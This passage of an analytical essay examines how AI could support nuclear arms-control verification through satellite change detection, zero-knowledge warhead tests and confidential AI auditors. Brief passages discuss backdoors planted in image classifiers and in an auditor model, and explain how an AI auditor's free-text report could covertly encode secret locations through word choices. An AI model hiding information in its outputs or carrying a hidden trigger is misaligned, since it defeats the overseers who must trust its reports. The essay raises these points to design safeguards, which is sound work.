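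Morić and Korda propose counting warheads in much the same way. The host would take the nose cone off a missile the other side had chosen and leave the re-entry vehicles in the open until a satellite had passed. They think covers would be unnecessary, since no satellite could make out a warhead's design from several hundred kilometres away. Other countries could take the same picture, so the two sides would agree on the time in secret and keep the exposure short.

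A photograph cannot show whether a re-entry vehicle holds a real warhead or a dummy, whereas New START inspectors could use radiation detectors on an object that the host had declared non-nuclear. Morić and Korda reply that counting re-entry vehicles still gives an upper limit on the number of warheads, and that a host gains little by passing off dummies as warheads. This argument works for a ceiling on deployed warheads but not for an agreement to dismantle them, because the host would then gain by presenting dummies.

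Image resolution is a more serious difficulty. In the paper's table, the closest entry to counting warheads is counting weapon components, which appears to require images about three times sharper than the one Trump tweeted. A re-entry vehicle is larger than most components, so the table may overstate the resolution needed, but negotiators could not rely on the method without testing it. They could instead use a counting rule, which assigns every missile of a given type a fixed number of warheads, much as New START did for bombers. This is easy to check because it only requires counting missiles. But if the assigned number is lower than the missile can carry, the rule does not stop a state from loading more.

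Stored weapons are even harder to check. FAS estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons (shorter-range ones that New START did not cover) and the United States has about 200. Satellites cannot count weapons inside a bunker, so Morić and Korda would have them monitor the entrances. Each side would declare its storage sites and stop undeclared heavy traffic there, and might put concrete blocks in front of the bunkers so that removing a weapon required a crane. This could show that a large stock had stayed where it was, but not how large it was. To confirm that other sites held no weapons, they would want inspectors to visit once before satellites took over, so the plan would still require entering a rival's territory.

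### What AI adds

An analyst can judge one photograph of a silo door without help, but software becomes useful when there are thousands of sites and several satellite passes a day. The Federal Foreign Office described an approach in which software compares each new image with earlier ones and flags changes, and an analyst examines only what it flags.

Radar makes comparisons between satellite passes more sensitive. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Each echo has a phase, which depends on the exact distance from the satellite to the ground. If nothing has moved between two passes, the phases match. A truck crossing a field disturbs the soil enough to break the match, so its track shows up after the truck has gone. Morić and Korda show such tracks near a military base at Yelnya in western Russia, formed over a few days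 before the invasion of Ukraine. They propose making storage sites easier to watch by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, since a truck would disturb either one but wind would not.

One demonstration of AI uses radar images from 2020 of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Software detected and classified the aeroplanes and helicopters there, and a comparison between passes showed which had moved. Villamil Lopez (2023), in *Change detection for monitoring of man-made objects*, explains why a monitor needs both steps. If one bomber leaves and another of the same type parks in its place, software that only recognises aircraft will report no change. But the radar phase will be different, because the second aircraft will not stand in exactly the same position. The combined method can still make mistakes. In one example with four images, it gave contradictory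 dates for an aircraft that had probably never moved, apparently because something next to it had moved.

Software can also combine sources that are weak on their own. In Morić and Korda's scheme for bombers, radar monitors the base in all weather, and when the sky clears the system directs a sharper camera to read the codes on the aircraft. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how the body preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests, combining seismic readings with sound in the air and sea and with traces of radioactive material. The seismic readings help because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another. But software has many earthquakes to learn from and very few recent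 nuclear tests, so small explosions in unfamiliar regions are hard to identify.

### How often the software is wrong

An image of one air base does not show how reliable the software would be at another. Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024), including Carlos Villamil Lopez, who had helped FAS with the Dyagilevo images, tested this in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*. They used 60 radar images of five airports, taken between 2015 and 2019, in which human experts had labelled 1,614 aircraft of four types. They trained neural networks to pick out the aircraft, then tested two of the networks on conditions missing from the training images. The table gives the share of aircraft of one type that each network found.

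| Test images | Simple network | InceptionV3, a more complex network |
|---|---|---|
| Same airports and conditions as in training | 97% | 98% |
| An airport missing from training | 72% | 85% |
| Radar angles missing from training | 45% | 66% |
| Winter, missing from training | 51% | 53% |

The last two rows come from one airport, where both networks had found nearly every aircraft under familiar conditions. Snow was a problem because it reflects radar about as brightly as an aircraft's tail and fuselage.

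Villamil Lopez got better results with snow, using a network that compares each part of an image with a library of known examples. He measured its average precision, which is 1 if the software finds every aircraft without a false alarm. The network scored 0.96 on winter images after training on other seasons. But it scored 0.04 for one type of aircraft at an unfamiliar airport, because the aircraft there were parked at an angle to the radar that the training images did not include. In another test, with only 13 training examples of a type, it missed eight of nine aircraft.

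These networks are small and outdated by 2026 standards, and newer models may well cope better with unfamiliar conditions. The shortage of labelled examples is harder to fix. Civilian researchers can label airliners and common military aircraft, but nobody outside Russia has thousands of images of a new Russian missile launcher in every season and from every angle. Cooperative technical means could supply such images, since a host that regularly exposes its launchers for counting also provides labelled examples.

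Besides missing violations, monitoring software can raise false alarms. Software that checks 1,000 sites once a week makes 52,000 checks a year. If 1 percent of those checks produce a false alarm, analysts will face 520 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If the rate is 0.01 percent, they will face about five a year.

Real violations are rare, so most alarms may be false even if the software is quite good. Suppose that ten of the 52,000 checks cover a real violation and the software catches nine. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be real, compared with nearly two thirds at the 0.01 percent rate. An intelligence agency could handle ten false alarms a week, because an analyst can look at each image and dismiss most of them, but the agreement would soon collapse if a government sent its rival ten accusations a week.

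Combining sensors can close much of this gap. If an alarm counts only when a second sensor confirms it, and each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the combined rate is 0.01 percent. But two sensors that each catch 90 percent of violations will together confirm only 81 percent. These figures also assume that the sensors' mistakes are unrelated, and a decoy with a metal skin might fool a camera and a radar at once.

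Pulella and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at a real false-alarm rate. At the unfamiliar airport, the better network wrongly labelled one of 637 background patches as an aircraft, or 0.16 percent. If each check covered one patch, that rate would produce about 80 false alarms in 52,000 checks. But a patch is a small square of an image, and a base contains many of them. If each check covered 150 patches, the number of background patches the researchers drew from each image, about one check in five would raise a false alarm, or roughly 11,000 a year. Most of these patches held man-made objects that resemble aircraft on radar, so ordinary ground should cause fewer errors, and a single mistake is weak evidence for any rate. Still, because the estimate depends so heavily on how many patches each check covers, a negotiator needs the false-alarm rate per site rather than the rate per patch,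 which researchers usually measure.

### Ways to beat the monitors

The aircraft in these tests were parked in the open, but a cheating state would try to deceive observers. It could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo, cover a loaded one, work under a roof, or assemble weapons in small laboratories where there is little to photograph. Allison and Herzog expect AI to help states hide secret programmes, for example by replacing some of the specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

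The paper illustrates the race between hiding and detecting with a simple index, the ability to hide minus the ability to detect. It sets the index at 20 − 50 = −30 today, so detection is ahead. It assumes that hiding will improve steeply and then level off, because commercial demand drives general-purpose AI, while detection improves in jumps after a crisis. The starting numbers are judgements, so the index cannot show whether or when hiding might overtake detection. The paper makes a more concrete point about institutions, which is that good detection software may sit unused for years while agencies argue over sovereignty, commercial secrets and how to validate it. National monitoring avoids part of this delay because a state can run whatever software it likes on its own images.

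The AI that analyzes satellite images is also a target. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research on patterns that hide objects from aerial detection software and on "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data to make a network misread certain images. It also cites 2023 reports of strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea. Deliberately jamming a radar satellite would at least be obvious, and it would break the promise not to interfere.

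Camouflage patterns are a problem in triage. An analyst would not mistake a painted bomber for a field, but no analyst will see the image if the software finds nothing unusual in it. A simple defence is to have people check a random sample of the images that the software cleared. If they checked 2 percent, or about 20 images a week in the example above, a violation that stayed visible at one site for six months would have about a 41 percent chance of appearing in the sample. After a year the chance would be 65 percent. Larger samples would raise these chances, and a state hiding something for several years would run a considerable risk of being caught.

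Morić and Korda favor commercial imagery partly because a government could publish it to prove a violation without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But now that anyone can generate a convincing satellite photograph, the accused state can claim the published image is fake. The accusing government would not be fooled, since it can take its own pictures, but legislators and allied publics might be, unless several companies from different countries had photographed the same site.

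Morić and Korda do not claim that their plan solves all of this. They present it as an interim arrangement to keep some limits and contact in place until inspections become possible again. They also argue that deception gets more expensive as it grows. One hidden warhead needs little support, but a hidden force large enough to matter needs storage, guards, fences and transport, and must stay hidden for years while the number of satellites rises. The argument also holds in Coe and Vaynman's model. With the invented numbers used earlier, doubling the cost of one period of secret arming from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the detection chance a closed deal needs from 0.43 to 0.31.

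They also reply that inspections seldom caught violations directly, and that a state's refusal to cooperate or explain was a better warning sign. A host that would not open a silo door would give that warning within days. This seems right to me for large violations, but they go too far in suggesting that satellites could offer the same transparency as New START's full system.

 Elsewhere in the same plan they concede that satellites alone would at first be less likely to detect cheating.

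### Finding missiles in order to count them

The strongest reason for a state to resist better monitoring is that the same software could help its rival destroy its missiles. Mobile launchers are meant to survive an attack so that their owner can always retaliate. In peacetime, Russia and China keep theirs in garrison, where a surprise attack could hit them without sophisticated tracking. Tracking matters in a crisis, once the launchers have dispersed onto roads and into shelters. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still locate most of them, although the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. A later article by Pimpale, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), warns that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which no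 state has been able to do for decades.

Morić and Korda's plan partly separates counting launchers from tracking them. Launchers are marked and exposed only in garrison, at bases whose locations New START already required Russia to declare, and crews may hide the marks on patrol. The regular pictures that make counting reliable weaken this separation, because they are also good training data for software that searches forests and roads for the same vehicles. Tunnels and decoys protect launchers from attack but make the count unreliable, so an agreement would have to allow them on patrol and forbid them in garrison.

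In Coe and Vaynman's model, tracking software that is also useful in war can make a closed deal harder to reach. Suppose better tracking changes the two sides' expected payoffs in a conflict from 6 and 3 to 6.3 and 2.8, even though no inspector enters a base. The detection chance that a closed deal needs then rises from 0.43 to about 0.52. Software that raised detection from 0.3 to 0.6 would still make the deal possible, but software that raised it only to 0.5 would not, although 0.5 would have been enough if tracking had no military use. A government cannot avoid this shift by refusing to sign, because its rival can build the software anyway, but it can decide whether to supply the training pictures.

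### Which limits this could support

Outside monitoring is best suited to limits on things that are large, slow to build and hard to disguise, such as silos, heavy bombers and missile submarines. It also suits a freeze on building new silos. A ban on nuclear tests is another good candidate because tests send seismic waves through the ground, although very small ones may escape notice. AI makes these limits cheaper to check and quicker to enforce, but states could verify much of this before modern AI existed.

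A ceiling on mobile launchers is feasible if the host marks and exposes them. AI matters more here because someone must compare thousands of images of vehicles that come and go. A ceiling on deployed missiles would depend on open doors and on government satellites sharper than the commercial ones. Both limits would work better with a generous margin, so that miscounting a few launchers could not change the military balance.

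Remote monitoring can verify few limits on warheads. Satellites could support a counting rule, or perhaps a high ceiling like New START's 1,550, under which a few dozen extra warheads would not matter much. In its assessment for 2024, the State Department could rule out a large Russian violation but not a small one, which is roughly the precision to expect without the host's help. Satellites could also help to check a promise to keep non-strategic weapons in storage. They could not verify a cap on the total number of warheads, the dismantling of particular weapons or a ban on assembling new ones, because the evidence is inside buildings. Production of fissile material is an intermediate case. According to the Federal Foreign Office, air sampling could reveal secret plutonium separation more easily than most other activities, while centrifuge plants for enriching uranium would be the hardest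 to find.

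## Can AI make inspections prove compliance without exposing secrets?

Satellites cannot see into a bunker, so verifying a cap on stored warheads, or a promise to dismantle some, requires sending in a person or a machine. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that the host cannot check what a human inspector remembers. A machine might protect secrets better, provided both sides can establish what it records and what information leaves it. In the trade-off model, such a machine would raise the chance of detecting cheating without improving the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict.

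### Information barriers

Since the 1990s, engineers have worked on machines meant to verify compliance without exposing secrets. Most designs rely on an information barrier, a sealed system that measures a warhead in detail, analyses the measurements internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* describes two ways to test whether an object is a real warhead. In the attribute approach, the system checks for properties that both sides agree any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, took this approach in a joint project from 1996 to 2002, but a host that knows the thresholds also knows what else would pass. In the template approach, the system compares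 each warhead's radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. This is harder to fool, but someone has to supply the reference warhead.

Either way the secret is inside the box, which is as hard to trust as the electronic seals that Brotz and colleagues studied. Even if both sides build it together, the host will probably keep it between inspections and could tamper with it. Extra protection for one side makes the electronics more complicated and harder for the other side to check. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) write in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that engineers have so far found it difficult to build a barrier like this that both sides trust.

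### Checking a warhead without measuring it

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a test in which the box never holds the secret. They borrowed cryptography's zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their illustration, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she did this honestly. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. Bob doesn't know how many marbles the buckets held beforehand, so he learns nothing else.

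The warhead version, which the three published in 2014, uses neutrons in place of marbles. The two sides first agree on a total, say 1,000, which is the number each detector would record with nothing between it and the neutron source. The host then measures a genuine warhead in private. Different parts of the warhead block different shares of the neutrons, so the pattern recorded behind it is like an X-ray and highly secret. If 400 neutrons register at one position, the host preloads that position's detector with 600. During the inspection the warhead lets through another 400, so that detector ends at 1,000, as does every other. The inspector sees a uniform picture that anyone could have predicted before the test.

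A host could try to pass off a fake by preparing a false preload to match it. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random, after the host has prepared the preloads, which one goes with which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. Suppose the fake lets through 500 neutrons where a real warhead lets through 400:

| Object | With the honest preload (600) | With the false preload (500) |
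|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (adds 400) | 1,000 | 900 |
| Fake (adds 500) | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The cheat works only if the inspector happens to pair the false preload with the fake, which has a one in two chance with two objects and two preloads. The host has to prepare new preloads for every round, so the chance of escaping detection for five rounds is 1 in 32, about 3 percent. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) rounded this to 95 percent confidence of catching the cheat after the fifth round.

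These odds assume that a wrong pairing is always detected. Neutron counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of the total, or about 32 for a total of 1,000, so a gap of 100 at one detector would stand out but a gap of 30 would not. Philippe and colleagues therefore include the chance that a mismatch passes unnoticed. If that chance is 10 percent, a cheating host has a 55 percent chance of passing one round and about a 5 percent chance of passing five. Testing more objects at once also makes cheating harder. With a reference and nine declared warheads, a cheating host has at best a 19 percent chance of passing a single round.

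The protocol also gives the host a reason to be honest, because a mismatch leaves part of the secret pattern visible in the detectors, while a passed test reveals nothing.

### What experiments have shown

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at Princeton with objects made of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so the detector itself has no electronics for either side to tamper with. The researchers preloaded seven tubes to match one arrangement of cubes, hid the object under a hood and exposed it to neutrons ten times, for about four minutes each.

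The results were indistinguishable from ordinary noise when the object matched the preload, but the difference was unmistakable when the researchers swapped the arrangement from left to right, or added or removed one steel cube. The hardest change to detect was replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one. A matching object would produce a deviation as large as the one they saw about 1.3 percent of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences of this size.

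The experiment shows that the physics works for simple objects seen from one angle, but it involved no plutonium or uranium. Earlier computer simulations by Glaser and colleagues suggested that a related version of the method would detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a warhead's core, but simulations cannot show how the equipment would perform in a guarded building with a suspicious host.

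In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia panel (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues) reviewed the 2014 proposal and found that its main gap was the reference warhead. The test shows only that objects match, so a host could pass every round with identical empty containers. The inspector needs one warhead authenticated by some other means. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests taking one from an active-duty missile during an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site. Both sides would then have to guard that warhead for as long as the agreement lasted, because every later test depends on it.

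The panel also found ways an honest host could lose secrets. If the object sits slightly out of line with the preloaded pattern, its internal edges appear as strips of high and low counts. Stopping the neutron source early exposes part of the preload, and never starting it exposes all of it. The strips from a small, constant misalignment might not be visible in one test but could become readable after a hundred.

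Cryptographic tests are easy to repeat because computers can exchange thousands of messages, but a neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that anyone could do many more than tens per object. More tests also make false accusations more likely. If each measurement wrongly rejected a genuine warhead 1 percent of the time, five rounds with two genuine objects would produce at least one false rejection about 10 percent of the time.

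Bob also cannot use a proof of this kind to convince anyone else, because he could have made up the record of the exchange himself. Cryptographers usually want this property, but governments need evidence that will persuade legislatures and allies. A photograph of detectors that all show 1,000 bubbles would persuade only people who already trusted the inspectors.

### A neural network in place of the reference warhead

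A team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a centre of Chinese nuclear weapons research, has tried to use AI to remove the need for a reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes their neural network, trained on simulated warheads and fakes to classify an object without comparing it with another.

In this scheme, the host declares its nuclear material, and both sides run the simulations and train the network together, then seal the software. At the inspection, a neutron source makes any uranium-235 in the object split and release neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60 percent of which the host has plugged in a secret random pattern. The wall scatters the neutrons enough to hide the round shape of the warhead's core. The network takes the counts from an array of bubble detectors and returns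 1 if there is enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction and 0 if there isn't. The two sides repeat the test with different hole patterns.

Only simulations support this so far. Lyu and colleagues illustrate crude fakes, with the uranium's enrichment cut from 96 percent to 49 percent or 4 of the core's 12 kilograms missing, and they do not report the network's error rate. The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. The researchers count this as a success because it suggests that the result does not depend on the warhead's design, but it also means that a host could hand over loose uranium for dismantlement and keep the warhead. The scheme would therefore suit a limit on weapons-grade uranium better than a limit on warheads.

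The secrecy claim also needs more work. Lyu and colleagues support it by comparing detector images with and without the wall, but an inspector who averaged the results over many random walls might recover part of the original pattern. Joint training is also difficult because the inspecting side would learn any real designs used in the simulations, but if the designs were invented, it could not be sure that the network works on real warheads.

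The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a report from the South China Morning Post, reports that the team had trained the system but still had to convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets and persuade other countries to use it.

### An AI that reads the records

Neutron beams cannot verify compliance with many limits. They cannot show, for example, whether a laboratory has worked on a banned weapon or a factory has made more missiles than it declared. Inspectors would normally find this out by reading files and talking to staff, which also exposes them to unrelated secrets. A language model could read the files instead.

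In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research organisation Forethought describes how two parties could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor would go through all of one party's data and ask for anything important that seemed to be missing. It would then write a report for both parties, giving its conclusions and assessing whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operators would delete the data from the auditor's servers. In a more ambitious version, the parties would not need to trust an operator, because they could check for themselves that the hardware was running the right program and could not store or transmit anything else. Forethought also imagines robot inspectors that visit offices and interview employees.

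Forethought presents this as one form of what the engineer Eric Drexler calls structured transparency, which broadly means releasing chosen conclusions from a body of information while keeping the rest hidden. The auditor could have complete access, and the parties would bargain over which answers the auditor may release and to whom, rather than over how much access to allow, as they do in an ordinary inspection.

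The same idea could apply inside a country, where an AI system could compare a ministry's records with its public statements and report inconsistencies without releasing the records. Forethought thinks current systems could already do the core of this work reasonably well. It considers confidential monitoring between rivals much harder, because the inspected party may manipulate the data, possibly with its own AI.

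The proposal is still only a design. Forethought suggests starting with legal audits (checking that the documents a company withheld from a court were really privileged), financial audits and supply chain checks. It also proposes building a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit. A state could fill an archive with consistent, plausible and entirely false records, and AI makes such records easier to produce. An AI auditor with only files would be checking the host's account of itself, whereas a neutron test measures the inspected object.

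### What each side would have to check

Even if the two governments put the auditor on one computer in a guarded room, with no outside connection, they would still need to check the hardware, the model and the output.

The two sides could check the hardware by having the inspector choose at random, as in the warhead protocol. The host supplies ten identical computers, and the inspector picks one for the audit and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one machine, it has a 10 percent chance of escaping detection. If it has tampered with more, the inspector will take home at least one of them. But dismantling a modern chip may not reveal every alteration, and the inspector can never take home the audit machine, because it has read the host's secrets. The inspector can take home the warhead protocol's bubble detectors, because they hold nothing secret after a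 passed test.

Checking the model is harder. Both sides can confirm that the sealed copy is the one they agreed on and run it on as many test cases as they like. But tests cannot cover every possible input, so neither side can yet rule out a hidden backdoor that makes the model misbehave in circumstances its maker chose.

The host has most reason to worry about the auditor's output. A hundred yes-or-no verdicts can reveal at most a hundred bits of information, provided that their timing is fixed and nothing else leaves the room. A written report of the kind Forethought describes could reveal far more. Each free choice between two equally natural wordings can carry one bit, and 36 bits are enough to identify a 100-metre square anywhere on Earth. A report with a few dozen such choices could reveal the location of a secret base while appearing to discuss something else. The obvious precaution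 is to restrict the auditor to an agreed list of answers.

If an inspection reports only "yes" or "no", the inspecting state doesn't learn what the violation was, and the accused state can blame a software error. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the US and Soviet governments agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose, which a "no" would not have settled. One compromise would be for a "no" to trigger a fuller inspection under rules agreed in advance, so that a host reveals more secrets only after failing the first check.

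Erasing the data is the simplest part if the hardware stays in the room, because both sides can watch as a machine that never had a network connection is shredded. Neither could verify that a company had deleted files from its servers, since somebody might have kept a copy.

### What the December 2026 cryptography announcement changes

A remote auditor depends on cryptography to keep the host's files unreadable in transit and to prove that nobody has altered a sensor's readings or replaced the model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do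 not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

For inspections, the immediate lesson is to use those newer schemes. But the announcement also shows how unevenly knowledge about cryptography can be spread. The companies told the US government first, and the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, had asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). A Russian or Chinese official would have to assume that American experts know of undisclosed flaws, and might therefore refuse any scheme the American side proposed. Weapons secrets also stay sensitive for decades, so a rival could store encrypted inspection data today and still find it useful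 if somebody later discovers a way to read it.

Moving to new schemes does not remove this worry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the company used its Claude model in July to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. But the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks such attacks come at a good time, while the world is still choosing its new schemes, and that in the best case people will have more confidence in whichever schemes survive.

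AI can also help write mathematical proofs that software is secure, and a computer can check each step. But such a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this point about proofs in cryptography, where experts often have to check that the theorem states what they meant. In an inspection system, a proof that a program prints only "yes" or "no" would not rule out information leaking through how long the program takes to answer.

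The warhead protocol avoids most of these problems because its secrecy does not depend on a hard mathematical problem. A uniform set of bubble counts contains nothing to decrypt, however capable the rival's AI is. An isolated computer in a guarded room offers nearly the same protection, because a rival cannot decrypt data it never receives. The announcement therefore weakens the case for remote confidential monitoring more than the case for machines that stay on site.

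### Is software easier to check than a person?

Vaynman judges that AI lowers demonstrable control because governments keep their AI secret and neural networks are opaque. The opposing argument is that software has advantages over human inspectors because two governments can copy it, test it on thousands of cases, keep it in a locked room and destroy it afterwards. A host also cannot verify a human inspector's loyalties, as the CIA's agents in the Iraq inspection teams showed.

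Each argument is right about a different kind of system. Vaynman was mainly concerned with AI that one state builds and uses to analyse what it collects, so the host cannot control what the rival infers. A jointly built system that stays in the host's country and returns one of two answers gives the host more control than it has over a human visitor. This advantage shrinks as the task becomes more complex. Engineers can test a small network that classifies neutron counts on simulated objects until both sides are satisfied. A model that can interpret a weapons laboratory's archive is much harder to test, and it can find far more that the host wants to keep hidden.

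A commercial model would also be exposed to its maker's security weaknesses. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a state. An intelligence service that stole the model could study it for ways to deceive it. A purpose-built model that both governments can examine from the start would be less capable, but neither side would have a private advantage in understanding it.

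Joint practice would help with the remaining doubts. Vaynman notes that member states understand the test-ban treaty's monitoring tools partly because the treaty's organisation rehearses inspections with them. Rivals could also rehearse confidential inspections, using dummy warheads and invented archives, and each side could reward its own experts for making the system leak or give a wrong verdict. They could start without a treaty and without using any real secrets.

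## Would better AI-enabled defences make restraint safer?

Satellites and inspections can reveal that a rival is cheating, but they cannot protect a state from the weapons the rival has built. A state with good defences has less to lose if the warning comes late, so it can accept agreements that would otherwise be too risky. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains when this reasoning holds.

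### Jervis's four cases

Jervis starts from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each would most like to share the stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone will run after a rabbit has reason to run first. A hunter who will starve without supper takes the rabbit even if he mostly trusts the others, while a well-fed one can wait to see what they do. A state that a surprise attack could destroy is like the starving hunter.

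Whether a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis measures this balance in two ways. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. If waiting is better, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war.

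It also matters whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor's weapons reveal its intentions, and governments can easily identify which weapons to ban. Few weapons are purely defensive, though. Fortifications come close because they cannot advance, but Hitler built them too, and a state can use forts to hold one frontier while it attacks across another. Anti-aircraft missiles are useful only when enemy aircraft come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

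Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The security dilemma persists, but states of similar strength can often all be safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can still pay; peaceful states get some warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to build offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves |

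Jervis thinks most of history resembles the case in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike, because armies and mobile guns can both hold ground and take it. His most instructive example is Europe before 1914, where leaders expected attackers to win quickly and so raced to arm and then to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, France and Germany could each have made their frontiers almost impregnable, and nobody would have gained by moving first. Leaders who have to guess how AI will affect a war could similarly overestimate either attack or defence.

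The distinction between offensive and defensive forces is also less useful in negotiations than in theory, because governments tend to call the weapons they favour defensive, as they did between the world wars.

### Defensive stability

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could move rival powers from the doubly dangerous case to the doubly stable one. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he expects AI to expand what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, build and deploy complicated systems quickly and in large numbers. States could then build defences on a scale that nobody has been able to afford.

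Drexler thinks the usual question of whether a technology favours the attacker or the defender is misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on a similar scale. If a state could field a thousand interceptors for every incoming missile, even poor interceptors might be good enough. In his proposal, rivals would agree to build very large numbers of defensive systems, and verification would stop either side from building new offensive systems to overcome them.

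The weapons would also be "precisely constrained", so that each side could confirm that the other's weapons could not be used to attack. A simple example is an interceptor drone with too little battery to reach the border. Drexler relies on structured transparency to check such limits without exposing secrets. He calls the result defensive stability, in which each rival is secure because defence beats attack and each can see that the other's forces are defensive.

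He proposes doing this only when the risks of the race become frightening enough for leaders to act. Until then, governments would go on competing while analysts drew up contingency plans and unofficial experts from rival countries exchanged ideas. Leaders would then adopt the plans, and AI would speed up the negotiations and the construction. Arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies would have less reason to resist than under ordinary arms control, since they would get the work of building the defences and monitoring systems.

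The argument's weak point is how much it assumes AI can do. Drexler defends the feasibility of defence with what he calls a truism, that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that discussion becomes meaningless if people may credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow. His examples include a perfect missile defence, and Drexler's truism is open to the same criticism. Fearon also points out that a brilliant weapon design still has to be manufactured and requires thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Drexler expects AI to remove many of these obstacles, and his proposal depends on their removal.

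### Warnings and threats

Even if defensive stability were feasible, one government might understand this before its rival did. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler suggests that the first government should then press its rival to accept an arrangement that would benefit them both. The pressure would aim to overcome the rival's ignorance, bureaucratic habits or mistrust, rather than to extract concessions as ordinary coercion does. Drexler expects some officials on the rival's side to want the same outcome.

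He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, such as "If you attack our ally, we will use nuclear weapons". Carrying it out would also hurt the side that made it, so the other side may not believe it. A warning describes what will happen anyway because of the situation or the speaker's own interests, as in "If you attack us, we will defend ourselves". Under coercive cooperation, a government would warn its rival that an unrestrained AI arms race could destroy them both. Such a warning is more believable and less insulting than a threat.

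Drexler adds that a rival who understands the offer and still refuses may have hostile intentions, so arming more heavily would be a natural response and not a punishment. This reasoning is risky because a rival might refuse because it doubts the technology, or because the proposed defences would weaken its nuclear deterrent. Jervis observes that states often misread each other's behaviour because they underestimate how threatening they look themselves. The rival would also hear "we will have to arm if you refuse" as a threat.

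### Testing the payoffs

Drexler summarises the choice in a table. Each side either cooperates on defensive stability or seeks domination, and the numbers are illustrative values for A and B.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95 each | A −100, B 100 |
| A seeks domination | A 100, B −100 | ±100? for each |

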